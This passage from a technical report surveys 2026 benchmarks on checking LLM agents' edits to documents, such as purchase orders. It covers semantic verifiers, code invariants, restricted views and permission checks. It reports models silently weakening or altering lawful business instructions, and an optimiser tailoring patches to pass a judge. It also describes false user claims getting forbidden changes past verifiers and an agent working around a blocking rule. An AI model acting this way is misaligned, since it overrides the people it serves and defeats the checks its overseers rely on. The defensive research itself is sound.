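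A model can also pick a legal value with the wrong meaning. In *WordInferBench*, an agent that had to make a plain scatter chart set the chart type to 74, a valid code for a scatter chart with lines and markers. The right code was -4169.

A model sometimes substitutes a value it prefers. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of the requests, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. A request to change one number leaves less room to alter the instruction, so the rates are probably lower for small patches.

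**The wrong item.** Edit 7 changes L2 when the user asked for L1.

**Passages left unrevised.** Suppose the note says "Both units of L1 are for the Leeds office". The agent raises the quantity to 3 and corrects the amount and the total, but not the note, which is now false. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, found a similar case when they tested three commercial agents on 170 edits to Office files. One agent changed a report's rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but the report still listed a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time.

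**Lost content.** Suppose the note says "Deliver to the rear entrance. The gate opens at 9, so phone first if you are early." The user asks for a shorter version, and the agent keeps only the first sentence. The version check passes because the agent had the current note, unlike in edit 8, where it lost a delivery instruction while working from an outdated one. In Wu and Wu's test, an agent changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that a compliant invoice was also required. In another task, it apparently replaced an AVERAGE formula in a spreadsheet with its current result, which was correct at the time but would no longer update when the data changed.

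Code can catch part of each kind:

| Error | What an invariant can check | When that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The price matches an entry in an approved price list | The value has no list to match, such as a delivery date agreed by phone |
| Wrong item | Only the line that the user selected has changed | The user typed the request instead of selecting a line |
| Unrevised passage | Two fields agree, such as the total and the amounts | The dependent statement is in free text, or the dependency exists only in the conversation |
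| Lost content | No line, formula or protected passage has disappeared | The user asked for a deletion or a summary |

Changing the document's structure can let invariants catch more errors. If each line had a field for its destination, nobody would need to put "both units" in a note. But detecting some errors will always require the instruction. A price-list rule can confirm that L3 costs 12, but not that L3 is the product the user wanted.

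### DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues built the largest test of how much content LLMs damage when nobody checks their edits. Their April 2026 benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They ran 19 models on it.

The study used pairs of instructions that undo each other, because writing a correct answer for every edit would have been expensive. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

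For each field, a parser converts the document into structured data, and code compares the result with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score by many points, while changing it to 0.2 kg does not lower it.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
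| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Large losses, meaning drops of at least 10 points in one round trip, account for about 80% of the total damage, so a document usually stays almost intact through several edits and then loses a lot at once. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

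The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Comparing the number of lines or ingredients before and after an edit catches deletions but not a changed amount, so simple counts become less useful as models improve.

In the main test, the models returned whole files. A patch would have protected everything it didn't mention, but many of these tasks reorganise most of the document. The results therefore apply better to large restructurings than to changing three fields of an order. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for editing files and running code, their final scores fell by an average of six points.

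Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set of tools. It says production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised software, but doesn't measure by how much. Current models probably also do better than the published scores, which stop at GPT 5.4 and its contemporaries. GPT 5.4 scored almost five times as high as GPT 4o, a model 16 months older.

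### Whether models update everything a change affects

Wu and Wu's test from September 2026 includes a newer system, OpenAI's Codex with a GPT-6 model. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, but only 42 files passed all the checks. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. Codex passed 44 of 70 medium tasks. None of the three agents passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document.

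The zero partly reflects strict marking, since one missed check fails the whole task. Nobody has compared the automatic verdicts with human ones, and in one medium task the checker rejected a chart value for being more precise than the reference answer. But on the hard tasks, Codex averaged only 44 out of 100 on the checks that it had made the right changes.

Kikuta isolated dependent changes in a test on invoices, shopping carts and similar records. The models often left these changes out. The 120 records had about 10, 50 or 100 elements each, and larger records generally needed more dependent changes.

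Kikuta also tested whether five model calls per request would improve on a single attempt:

| Method | Change in records exactly right |
|---|---|
| The model revises its own patch four times | +0.5% to +8.2% |
| The model writes four patches, then selects one | +3.3% to +12.5% |
| Code keeps only changes on which all five patches agree | -13.2% to -21.3% |

Requiring agreement did badly because it discarded correct changes that only some of the patches included. Selection worked best for most models and mainly reduced omissions, with little effect on needless changes. So a model can often identify a more complete patch even when it doesn't reliably write one. Selection is easier than verification, though, because a model can compare four patches and find that one updates the delivery date and another doesn't, while a verifier with a single patch has to work out that the date should have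 changed.

### How a semantic verifier works

A semantic verifier is usually a second language model call that checks whether the edit correctly carries out the instruction. For the purchase order, its prompt would include the instruction, the committed and candidate states, and a list of every difference between them. Code should compute that list, because the patch alone doesn't show what a `copy` inserted or a `remove` deleted.

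The verifier also needs evidence for any new facts. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a verifier to monitor a customer-service agent. The verifier receives the company's policy, descriptions of the agent's tools, a graph of the correct procedure and the conversation so far. It may accept a customer's word about what they want, but facts about eligibility must come from a tool result. A verifier for purchase orders could follow the same rule, taking the quantity from the user's message and the price from the price list.

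The editing agent's own explanation is best left out of the model reviewer's input. Wahi (2026) warns in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that text written to persuade such a reviewer is close to the worst case for it.

For edit 7, the verifier might return this:

```json
{
  "findings": [
    { "path": "/lines/1/quantity",
      "evidence": "raise the quantity of L1 to 3",
      "reason": "The instruction names L1, but this line is L2.",
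      "requested": false }
  ],
  "missing": ["The quantity of L1 is still 2."],
  "verdict": "reject"
}
```

Ordinary code can check parts of this answer, such as whether the path exists and whether the quoted evidence appears in the instruction. PolicyGuide's code similarly discards any reference to a step or tool that doesn't exist.

The reason comes before the verdict so that the model can't commit to an answer first and justify it afterwards. Wahi measured the effect on a model that rated the quality of code in 54 software directories. Four rounds of changes to its instructions never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Moving the explanation ahead of the score raised it from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. (Another model, calibrated on human ratings, had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so this is only partly agreement with people.)

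A verifier with access to the confidential memo could also catch a paraphrase of it in the note, which an exact-text search would miss. But the verifier's explanation might repeat the memo, so the software should return only a fixed message to the editing agent.

### Blocking or advising

A blocking verifier prevents the commit until the edit passes its check. An advisory verifier reports its result to the agent or a person, who decides what to do. PolicyGuide is mostly advisory. After each user message, it intercepts the first unauthorised call that would change data and tells the agent which step is missing. If the agent repeats the call before the next user message, the call goes through.

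The choice depends on how often the verifier is wrong and how rare bad edits are. Suppose 1,000 edits pass the deterministic checks and 30 of them are wrong. A verifier that flags 80% of the wrong edits and 5% of the correct ones would flag 24 wrong edits and about 49 correct ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be mistaken, even though it classifies most edits correctly. Sending all 73 to a person would still be much less work than reviewing 1,000. The delay for review is usually worth it for a payment or an approval, but a warning may be enough for a change to the wording of a note.

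### The case for and against a model's judgement

A semantic verifier is useful because no other check interprets the instruction. It can connect "the rear entrance" with a missing delivery instruction or detect that "both units" no longer fits a quantity of 3, without anyone writing a rule for either. In *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit documents, the largest group of failures came from not checking the meaning the task required. Agents often reopened the finished file, but this general check missed specific mistakes.

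But a model can read the right evidence and still misjudge it. The judge in Wahi's code-quality tests gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive. In a contract review, another judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, because the agent hadn't flagged a stray semicolon. A third rejected a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

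Asking an LLM the general question of whether two documents match also works poorly. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to judge document similarity, its scores explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised parsers. A verifier for one edit may do better because it has an easier task and is given a list of differences. The result is still a good reason to write a parser for any content that code can compare.

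A verifier can also share the editor's mistakes. Suppose an editor gets 5% of edits wrong and a verifier misses 20% of wrong edits. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of all edits are wrong and get through. If the verifier instead misses every mistake the editor makes, all 5% get through. For example, a model that tends to weaken payment terms when it edits may also approve a weakened term when it reviews the edit.

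Using a different model may help, but not if both models lack the same information. If the user says "the first item" while looking at a list sorted by price, and both models receive the unsorted JSON, both will probably choose L1 when the user meant L2. The software needs to give them the list as it appeared on the screen.

A separate verifier can help even when it uses the same model as the agent. When Kang and colleagues gave the procedure graph directly to the agent, without a verifier, 32.5% of tasks in the telecom tests succeeded on all four attempts. With a separate verifier, 67.5% did. The verifier also needed a well-organised description of the rules. When it was given the raw policy text instead of the graph, 35.0% of tasks succeeded on all four attempts.

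### PolicyGuide compared with static code

Kang and colleagues also compared model verifiers with ToolGuard, which checks an agent's calls with code generated from the policy in advance. The customer asks for a forbidden change in 24 of their 50 airline tasks, and the agent should make a permitted change in the other 26. GPT 5.4 was the agent throughout and attempted each task four times. The table counts the tasks it got right all four times.

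| Guard | What does the checking | Forbidden changes (24) | Permitted changes (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 | 5 |
| ToolGuard | Static code | 21 | 5 |
| PolicyGuard | GPT 5.4, when the agent tries to change data | 24 | 5 |
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4, mainly after each user message | 22 | 9 |

ToolGuard and PolicyGuard are the most comparable, because both act when the agent proposes a call. PolicyGuard, which uses a model, handled every forbidden request correctly, while ToolGuard, which uses static code, missed three. On single attempts at permitted changes, the agent succeeded 44.2% of the time with PolicyGuard, 21.2% with ToolGuard and 43.3% with no guard. This suggests that ToolGuard's static code often interfered with correct work.

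PolicyGuide did better on permitted changes partly because it goes beyond verification and guides the agent through the whole procedure. Overall, it led ToolGuard by 31 tasks to 26, a difference small enough to be chance. In telecom support, which has long sequences of diagnostic steps, it led an unguarded agent much more clearly, by 70 of 114 tasks to 22.

The code was at a disadvantage because only 14 of the airline policy's 43 rules can be checked from the arguments of a call. The others depend on the conversation or on records the agent looked up earlier. Code could check more rules if it had access to stored records. In the retail policy, 14 of 28 rules depend only on stored data, such as whether an order is still pending. A model is better suited to checking whether the customer really agreed to a change.

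False claims from a user can also get a forbidden change past a model verifier. In 20 airline tasks, a simulated user made false claims to obtain such a change. The attack succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide's verifier added about $0.40 to the cost of each airline conversation and made it take almost six times as long.

### Why the model cannot overrule the code

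If a system has both kinds of check, it needs a rule for disagreements. Wahi's rule is that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, and never the reverse. With `Accept` for the full-state verifier's decision and `Meaning` for the semantic verifier's, the rule for the purchase order is:

```
Commit = Accept(S, Δ, Ŝ) ∧ Meaning(instruction, S, Δ, Ŝ)
```

An edit must pass both the code checks and the semantic verifier. The verifier can reject an edit that the code accepted, but it can't approve one that the code rejected, so adding it never weakens a guarantee. If the code ensures that every saved order has a correct total, that remains true however poor the verifier's judgement is. If the verifier could grant exceptions, the guarantee would hold only when the verifier was right. An agent could leave the total at 200, claim that the third unit was free, and get the order saved if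 the verifier accepted the explanation.

Sometimes the third unit really is free and the invariant is too strict. A person should then change the rule, for example by adding a discount field, so that the exception is on record and applies to later orders.

Wahi used this arrangement in PROCTOR, a system that repeatedly edits the instructions of AI agents to improve their work on contracts and code. One model proposes a patch to the instructions. Code then limits the number of changes, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the required output format is unchanged. A second model, called the Teacher, reviews the patch only after these checks. If the Teacher approves, the system applies the patch, runs the agent on test cases, and reverses the patch if the results get worse.

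Over about 50 rounds of editing, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were patches that the Teacher had approved but that made the agent worse. One of the six cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could read the patch but could not predict its effects. An order has no comparable test suite to run, so a bad edit that passes both verifiers may go unnoticed until the wrong goods arrive.

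Running the code first also saves money. In one run with 100 test cases, the mechanical checks cost almost nothing, proposing and reviewing a patch took about 15,000 tokens, and running the tests took about 45 million.

Wahi lists several problems that PROCTOR doesn't solve. No deterministic check corrects a judge that ranks a semicolon above an illegal contract term, or one that rejects a correct answer for its wording. The search for forbidden instructions finds only phrasings that somebody anticipated. The written guidance also no longer matched the code. It allowed four changes and three examples per patch, but the code rejected any patch with more than two changes or more than one example, so a model could follow the guidance exactly and still have its patch rejected.

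Retries create another weakness. The editing model gets up to three attempts and keeps the Teacher's earlier objections in its context, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better or may just be tailored to pass the Teacher's check. In an earlier case, an optimiser added terms that a judge scored highly to every explanation. The measured reasoning quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

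The evidence comes from one company's systems, one family of models and mostly small test sets, so the frequencies may differ elsewhere. The ordering rule doesn't depend on those frequencies, because it follows from requiring both checks to pass.

The software also has to handle a verifier that returns no verdict. In Wahi's early prototype, a faulty patch deleted a judge's scoring criteria, and the judge stopped returning readable ratings. The software replaced each missing rating with a 3 out of 5. That happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement. PolicyGuide lets the agent continue if its verifier fails, which keeps a conversation going. For a purchase order, if the verdict is missing, the software should hold the edit until the verifier or a person approves it.

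## Experiments that compare the checks

Two experiments compare schema validation, write permissions and full-state verification on the same faults. Bai and Cai ran six combinations of checks on PatchBench, a benchmark they built to test PatchOptic. Zhang and colleagues planted faults in PatchBoard and in two simpler systems. Both teams tested their own designs, so a check's score is more convincing if the way the check works can explain it.

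### How PatchBench works

Bai and Cai wrote PatchBench's 46 cases by hand. Ten are from finance, nine each from software and customer support, seven from medicine, six from science and five from marketing. Each case has a JSON document, an instruction, the rules for the step and the correct decision. The correct decision is to accept the edit in 22 cases and reject it in 24. The largest group has 18 cases in which a protected value could end up in a public field. In seven other cases, the rules permit the use of a sensitive value, so software that refused every such use would get them wrong.

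Every case runs in six settings:

| Setting | What the model sees | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| No control | The whole document | Nothing |
| Schema only | The whole document | The form of the output |
| Phase and path rules | The whole document | The phase and the write scope |
| View only | The fields the step may read | That the patch is well-formed |
| Verifier only | The whole document | Phase, write scope, source scope, application, schema and invariants |
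| View plus verifier | The fields the step may read | The same as verifier only |

The last setting is PatchOptic itself. GPT-5-mini and Mistral 7B, a much weaker model that runs on a local machine, wrote the patches. Each model attempted every case ten times in every setting, for a total of 5,520 runs.

The prompt gave the model the current phase and the permitted paths and told it to write nowhere else, so any violation happened despite a clear instruction. The prompt also included the case's identifier. Some identifiers describe the trap, such as `finance_L2_copy_customer_pii`, where "pii" means personal information, and this may have made violations either more or less likely.

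### Writes in the wrong phase or place

The first comparison counts edits like edit 2, which approves an order that is still in draft:

| Setting | Unsafe edits accepted per round, Mistral 7B | Unsafe edits accepted per round, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Schema only | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Phase and path rules | 0 | 0 |
| View only | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Verifier only | 0 | 0 |
| View plus verifier | 0 | 0 |

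A round is one pass through the 46 cases. Schema validation stopped some of these edits because a misplaced write can also break the schema, for example by adding a banned field. It accepted the edits that left a valid document. The restricted view made almost no difference, because a model can write to a field it has never seen and no code in the view-only setting checked the patch's paths against the permitted ones.

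The phase and path rules did as well as the full verifier, as expected, since the verifier runs the same two checks. For a system that only needs to control where and when an agent writes, these results give no reason to build more than those rules.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A case was included in this count only if a phase or path check reported a violation in at least one setting, so the count would omit any illegal write that every check missed. When a setting with these checks accepted a patch in such a case, Bai and Cai put it in a separate category instead of counting it as unsafe. An independent test would compare each saved document with the original and list any changes outside the permitted locations.

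The counts for the unguarded settings may also be slightly too high. With GPT-5-mini, the count covers about 3.1 cases per round, and the no-control setting has an unsafe acceptance for each. But the phase and path rules accepted about one of those cases per round, presumably because the model had written a different, permitted patch on that attempt, so some of the patches in the unguarded settings may have been harmless too.

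Bai and Cai ran Mistral 7B for ten rounds at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time. The number of leaks was the same in every round, so the ten rounds are close to a single round. The repetition makes the figures for these 46 cases precise but adds little information about other cases.

### Two ways for a hidden value to get out

Edit 4 copies the confidential memo with a `copy` operation, and in edit 6 the model types the memo's text itself. PatchBench tests both routes, and different checks stop them:

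| Setting | Prepared patches accepted, out of 9 | Runs with a leak, GPT-5-mini | Runs with a leak, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 9 | 31.5% | 23.9% |
| Schema only | 9 | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| Phase and path rules | 8 | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| View only | 9 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Verifier only | 0 | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| View plus verifier | 0 | 0.2% | 0% |

Bai and Cai submitted nine prepared patches that each read from a hidden field, without using a model. The phase and path rules stopped only one of them, through another check. The view-only setting accepted all nine because the software still applies each patch to the full document, including the hidden field.

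The verifier refused all nine patches because each contained a read outside the source scope. Bai and Cai wrote the patches to break that rule, so any correct implementation would refuse them. The test confirms that their code works and that the other four settings lack the rule. It does not estimate how often a model, or an attacker, would produce such a patch.

In the live runs, nearly all of the reduction in leaks came from the restricted view and very little from the verifier. When GPT-5-mini could see the protected value, it often typed it into a field it was allowed to edit, and the source-scope check doesn't cover typed text. The leak rate was slightly lower with schema validation, but this may be because schema validation rejected some edits for other reasons, and only accepted edits could count as leaks.

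With a restricted view, the model leaked in 3 of 460 runs (0.7%) without the verifier and 1 of 460 (0.2%) with it. All four leaks came from the medical case in which the model arrived at the hidden diagnosis without seeing it. These results are not evidence that a verifier further reduces leaks when the view is already restricted.

The rates of around 30% depend mostly on how many traps Bai and Cai set. On the 22 cases where the expected failure depends on the model seeing hidden data, the four full-document settings leaked in 51% to 59% of runs. An agent working on ordinary orders would meet far fewer such cases, though a benchmark of this kind can't measure how many.

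GPT-5-mini also helped to count its own leaks. Code flagged any output that resembled a protected value, and GPT-5-mini then classified the flagged outputs by whether they disclosed something. If it was too lenient, the true leak rates are higher than the reported ones. Bai and Cai partially cross-checked the results for Mistral 7B by separately counting exact copies of protected values in edits that should have been rejected. They found nine per round with phase and path rules, nine with the verifier alone and none with view plus verifier. The reviewed leak counts for those settings are the same, so the large effect of the view doesn't depend on the reviewing model.

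### Why view plus verifier blocked fewer traps

One result seems to favour the weaker protection. On the 24 cases where the correct decision is to reject, Mistral 7B's patches fared as follows:

| Setting | Rejected per round | Accepted per round | Accepted with an exact protected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase and path rules | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Verifier only | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| View plus verifier | 3 | 21 | 0 |

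Adding the view halved the number of rejections because the agent submitted different patches; the verifier's rules were the same. Suppose someone tells the agent to put the company's negotiating position in the purchase order's note. An agent that can see the memo may copy it, or may write outside its scope while trying to. An agent that has never seen the memo is more likely to make something up, such as "We hope to agree a fair price". The verifier accepts this because it is in a permitted field and breaks no rule.

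PatchBench counts that acceptance as a failure because the case is labeled "reject". But that label is right only if the model falls into the trap, and the view can prevent that, leaving no harmful edit to reject. The number of blocked traps is therefore a poor score for comparing settings with different views. The number of harmful edits that were saved is a better one, and by that measure the combination did best on leaks.

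Even with the view, some of the 21 accepted edits contained invented or irrelevant content, and an invented note on an order can mislead a supplier. The view replaced a confidentiality problem with errors of meaning, which the verifier can't detect.

In the table, the full-state verifier used alone accepted 18 of the 24 edits that should have been refused under the benchmark, the same number as the phase and path rules. Its additional source check could help only when the model wrote a patch that read from a hidden location. For accidental leaks by a model that can see everything, Bai and Cai's results give no reason to prefer the larger verifier to a path list.

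### Quality and cost of the accepted edits

GPT-5-mini's accepted edits scored about the same with and without the restricted view, although the restriction could have removed useful context. GPT-5-mini itself graded each accepted edit from 0 to 1, mainly on whether it covered all the required content. Its own edits scored 0.925 with no control, 0.928 with the view and 0.927 with the view plus verifier. These differences are much smaller than the variation between rounds.

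Bai and Cai also report a stricter measure, the share of accepted edits that scored at least 0.80 and leaked nothing. For GPT-5-mini this was 61% with no control, 80% with the view and 78% with the view plus the verifier. The content scores hardly moved, so the improvement comes from fewer leaks, and there is no sign that the view made the edits more accurate.

Mistral 7B's content score fell from 0.862 with no control to 0.837 with the smaller view alone, mostly because the model left more out. The score was 0.884 with the view and verifier together, and 0.916 with the verifier alone. However, only accepted edits were scored, so a check can raise the average by removing bad edits even if the model writes no better.

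Showing GPT-5-mini only the relevant fields also saved money, because it used 11% to 13% fewer tokens per run. The verifier makes no model calls.

PatchBench has no comparison that isolates the invariants, so it gives no figure for the forgotten total in edit 5. It also does not test edits based on an outdated version.

### Faults planted in PatchBoard

Zhang and colleagues' fault test covers similar ground with more attempts. They compared PatchBoard with two blackboards, meaning shared memories that several agents read and write. One was a plain blackboard and the other kept its contents as structured JSON. The team injected 200 faults of each type into each system:

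| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON that entered the shared state | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type that entered | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write that entered | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim that the system accepted | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Endless loop that the system stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

Structure alone removed most of the faults of form. It did much less about permissions, because an unauthorized write can have perfectly good structure, like edit 2. None of the 200 unauthorized writes got past PatchBoard's permission check. (Zero out of 200 still leaves room for a low failure rate.)

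The false claims fitted the schema and went to permitted locations, so the kernel's checks could not catch them. PatchBoard still accepted only 43% of them, compared with 66% for the structured blackboard. Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is the workflow around the kernel, since a PatchBoard task can include an agent that checks claims against evidence. If so, the improvement came from a semantic check, and a team that copied only the kernel would not get it.

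The loop test concerns agents that keep submitting edits with no effect, or keep switching the document between the same few states. Checks on a single edit would not detect such a loop, because each edit in it may be valid. A repeated state hash in PatchBoard's log shows that the document has returned to an earlier state. The kernel also counts consecutive invalid patches. When a count reaches its limit, the software can stop that line of work or send it to another agent.

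Zhang and colleagues chose both the faults and the comparison systems. The plain blackboard lacks most of the checks under test, so its high numbers mainly reflect their absence. Comparing the structured blackboard with PatchBoard is more informative. The difference is largest for unauthorized writes, where the structured blackboard, which has no permission checks, accepted 104 of 200 faults and PatchBoard, which has them, accepted none.

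### Whether the checks helped agents finish tasks

Software that refuses bad edits could still make a team of agents less productive. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. As baselines, they used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and Flock, in which agents share typed records on a blackboard. They ran 126 tasks five times each on each system, using only one model, Qwen-plus, and a limit of 20 steps.

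| System | Episodes solved, out of 630 | Success rate | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

The cost column shows average tokens divided by the success rate. Multiplying by the success rate gives about 38,500 tokens per episode for PatchBoard and 39,500 for Flock, so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success almost entirely because it succeeded more often.

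These experiments compare whole systems, which also differ in their agents' roles, prompts and division of work. For example, LangGraph had a supervisor and three subagents, while Flock had a planner and an executor. The 54-point gap between PatchBoard and LangGraph therefore does not measure the effect of validating patches alone.

Zhang and colleagues get closer to measuring that effect by removing parts of PatchBoard. Removing the patch and schema interface more than doubled the tokens per solved episode, and removing the restricted views cut success by a similar amount. Removing the other components had smaller effects. The smallest of three limits on view size, 1,000 characters, gave the best results. That fits the PatchBench finding for GPT-5-mini that a smaller view doesn't necessarily harm the work, although a household task probably needs less context than a long contract.

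In one representative run of the apple task, an agent tried to put the apple on the table before walking there. A verifying agent rejected the action, and the agent walked to the table first on its next attempt. The run used 40,300 tokens, of which 600, or 1.5%, went to schema fragments, views and patch instructions. Extra model calls used far more, with 2,400 tokens for the verifying agent and 2,300 for repairs and retries.

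The advantage disappeared when success depended on facts. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining evidence from several passages, PatchBoard, LangGraph and Flock had similar accuracy. Flock made the fewest unsupported claims, although it lacks PatchBoard's validator and write permissions. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit of their method, which is consistent with the finding that 43% of false claims got through.

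### Experiments that remove one check

A cleaner way to measure a check is to remove it and change nothing else. Neither team does this for invariants, but *PatchBench* (2026), a study of software repair, does it for a comparable check. It tests agents that fix security flaws in programs and is unrelated to Bai and Cai's benchmark of the same name.

Many workflows accept a repair if the program no longer crashes on the input that exposed the flaw. This benchmark also compares the program's output state on harmless inputs. Without that comparison, the share of flaws that agents appeared to have fixed was 8.1 percentage points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 of the patches by OpenAI's Codex that had failed only this check and found that none of them fixed the flaw, so the check raised no false alarms in this sample. The figure won't transfer from programs to purchase orders,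 but the result is direct evidence that checking the outcome of an edit can catch errors that checks of its form and immediate purpose miss.

The timing of a check can matter as much as its content. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests agents that change records in computing infrastructure. In one experiment, the researchers forced another write between the check and the save. Checking before writing produced unsafe writes 45.5% of the time, the same rate as not checking at all. When the software tied the write to the version it had read, no writes were unsafe. In a related test, someone withdrew the agent's permission after the software had checked it but before the change took effect, and 9.1% of writes were unsafe.

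### Newer models

No outside group appears to have replicated either Bai and Cai's experiment or Zhang and colleagues'. GPT-5-mini and Mistral 7B are also well behind current models. The deterministic checks work the same way with any model, but models can differ in how often they propose bad edits and in whether the rules cover those edits. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the question on other models and tasks.

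Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested schema validation alone on 300 restaurant orders. With the schema enforced, all four models produced valid output every time. Three of them also accepted orders that they should have refused or queried, such as cheese sauce for a customer who had asked for no dairy. The rate of such unsafe acceptances was 0% for GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model, 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 14.3% for Qwen3-30B and 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B. Even GPT-OSS got only 81.3% of the orders exactly right. A better model reduces the danger of relying on a schema, but the validity rate was 100% for all four models and so did not reflect their differences in safety.

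The evidence on restricted views is less reassuring than PatchBench's. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 write queries on health records. Without protection, a private value reached the model in 78.5% of trials. The team then replaced private data with placeholders, which trusted local software filled in again when it ran the query:

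| What the placeholder replaces | Trials in which a private value reached the model | Tasks solved, DeepSeek | Tasks solved, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | At most 0.33% | 52.3% | 6.2% |
| Only the private words | At most 1.0% | 84.2% | 76.8% |

Hiding whole fields also hid the structure that the models needed to write a working query. PatchBench found no such loss for GPT-5-mini, probably because its fields separate what a step needs from what must be hidden. Documents that mix the two in one field would need the finer method, which hides only part of the field. But on a second task, about shopping searches, that method still let private values reach the models in 7.1% and 12.0% of trials, compared with 0.7% when the placeholder replaced the whole field.

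The experiment measured what reached the model but not what it wrote afterwards. An editing system that used these placeholders would also need a source-scope rule for them. Otherwise the model could put the memo's placeholder in the note, and the software would fill in the memo, with the same result as edit 4.

Two other studies keep the enforcement code fixed and vary the model. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated settlement in which a ledger accepts or refuses every action. When they replaced the scripted inhabitants with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ledger still accepted no false reports of finished work, but none of the model's 2,581 reports was false, so this didn't test whether the ledger would refuse one. In a harder test, they fed false information to inhabitants that trusted its source. These inhabitants attempted 5,455 impossible actions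 as a result, and the ledger refused them all. The results come from the team's own simulation, with three runs per condition, and no agent in it was looking for a way around the rules.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to Bai and Cai's on permissions. Agents could request protected actions, such as paying an expense claim, but software released the payment only with a valid proof of approval. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The software carried out none of these requests. As with the nine prepared patches, this follows from the design, because the code is written to reject invalid proofs.

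The team also tested Llama with valid proofs that supported a false claim, which an attacker could produce by controlling enough of the people or accounts entitled to sign. Some of the resulting actions went through. In the purchase order, the equivalent would be a message sent from the manager's account by someone who had stolen the password. The phase is right, the path is permitted and the evidence is present, so a verifier would accept the approval whichever model proposed it.

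## Wrong refusals and what an agent does after a refusal

Suppose the supplier raises the price of L1 from 40 to 45 and the user asks the agent to update the order. The agent's patch correctly changes the price, the amount and the total, but the verifier refuses it because condition C forbids any change to the price of an existing line. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and here the verifier will wrongly refuse the same patch every time.

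A false refusal can do more harm than delaying the agent. If the agent then gets around condition C by deleting L1 and adding it back at 45 in separate edits, the rule has blocked the legitimate edit and allowed the workaround.

Most of the evidence here comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) and *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). Both study customer-service agents whose tool calls change database records, such as flight bookings. Neither tests document patches, but the mechanism is similar enough to be useful, because in both settings code examines a proposed write and the current data, then allows the write or returns a message to the model. The percentages don't carry over, since they depend on the rules, tasks and models. A customer-service agent can also ask the customer for a missing approval, while an editing agent may have nobody to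 ask.

### The precision of a rule

The precision of a rule is the share of its refusals that were right:

```
precision = correct refusals / all refusals
```

Suppose condition C refuses 20 patches in a month. Fifteen contain invented prices and five contain genuine price changes, so its precision is 75%. The company then switches to a better model that invents only three prices a month. The unchanged rule still refuses the five genuine changes, so its precision falls to three in eight, or 38%. A team therefore has to measure precision with the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

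Precision also doesn't count the faulty edits that a rule accepts. A rule whose only refusal was correct has perfect precision, even if it accepted many faulty edits.

### Four gates for airline bookings

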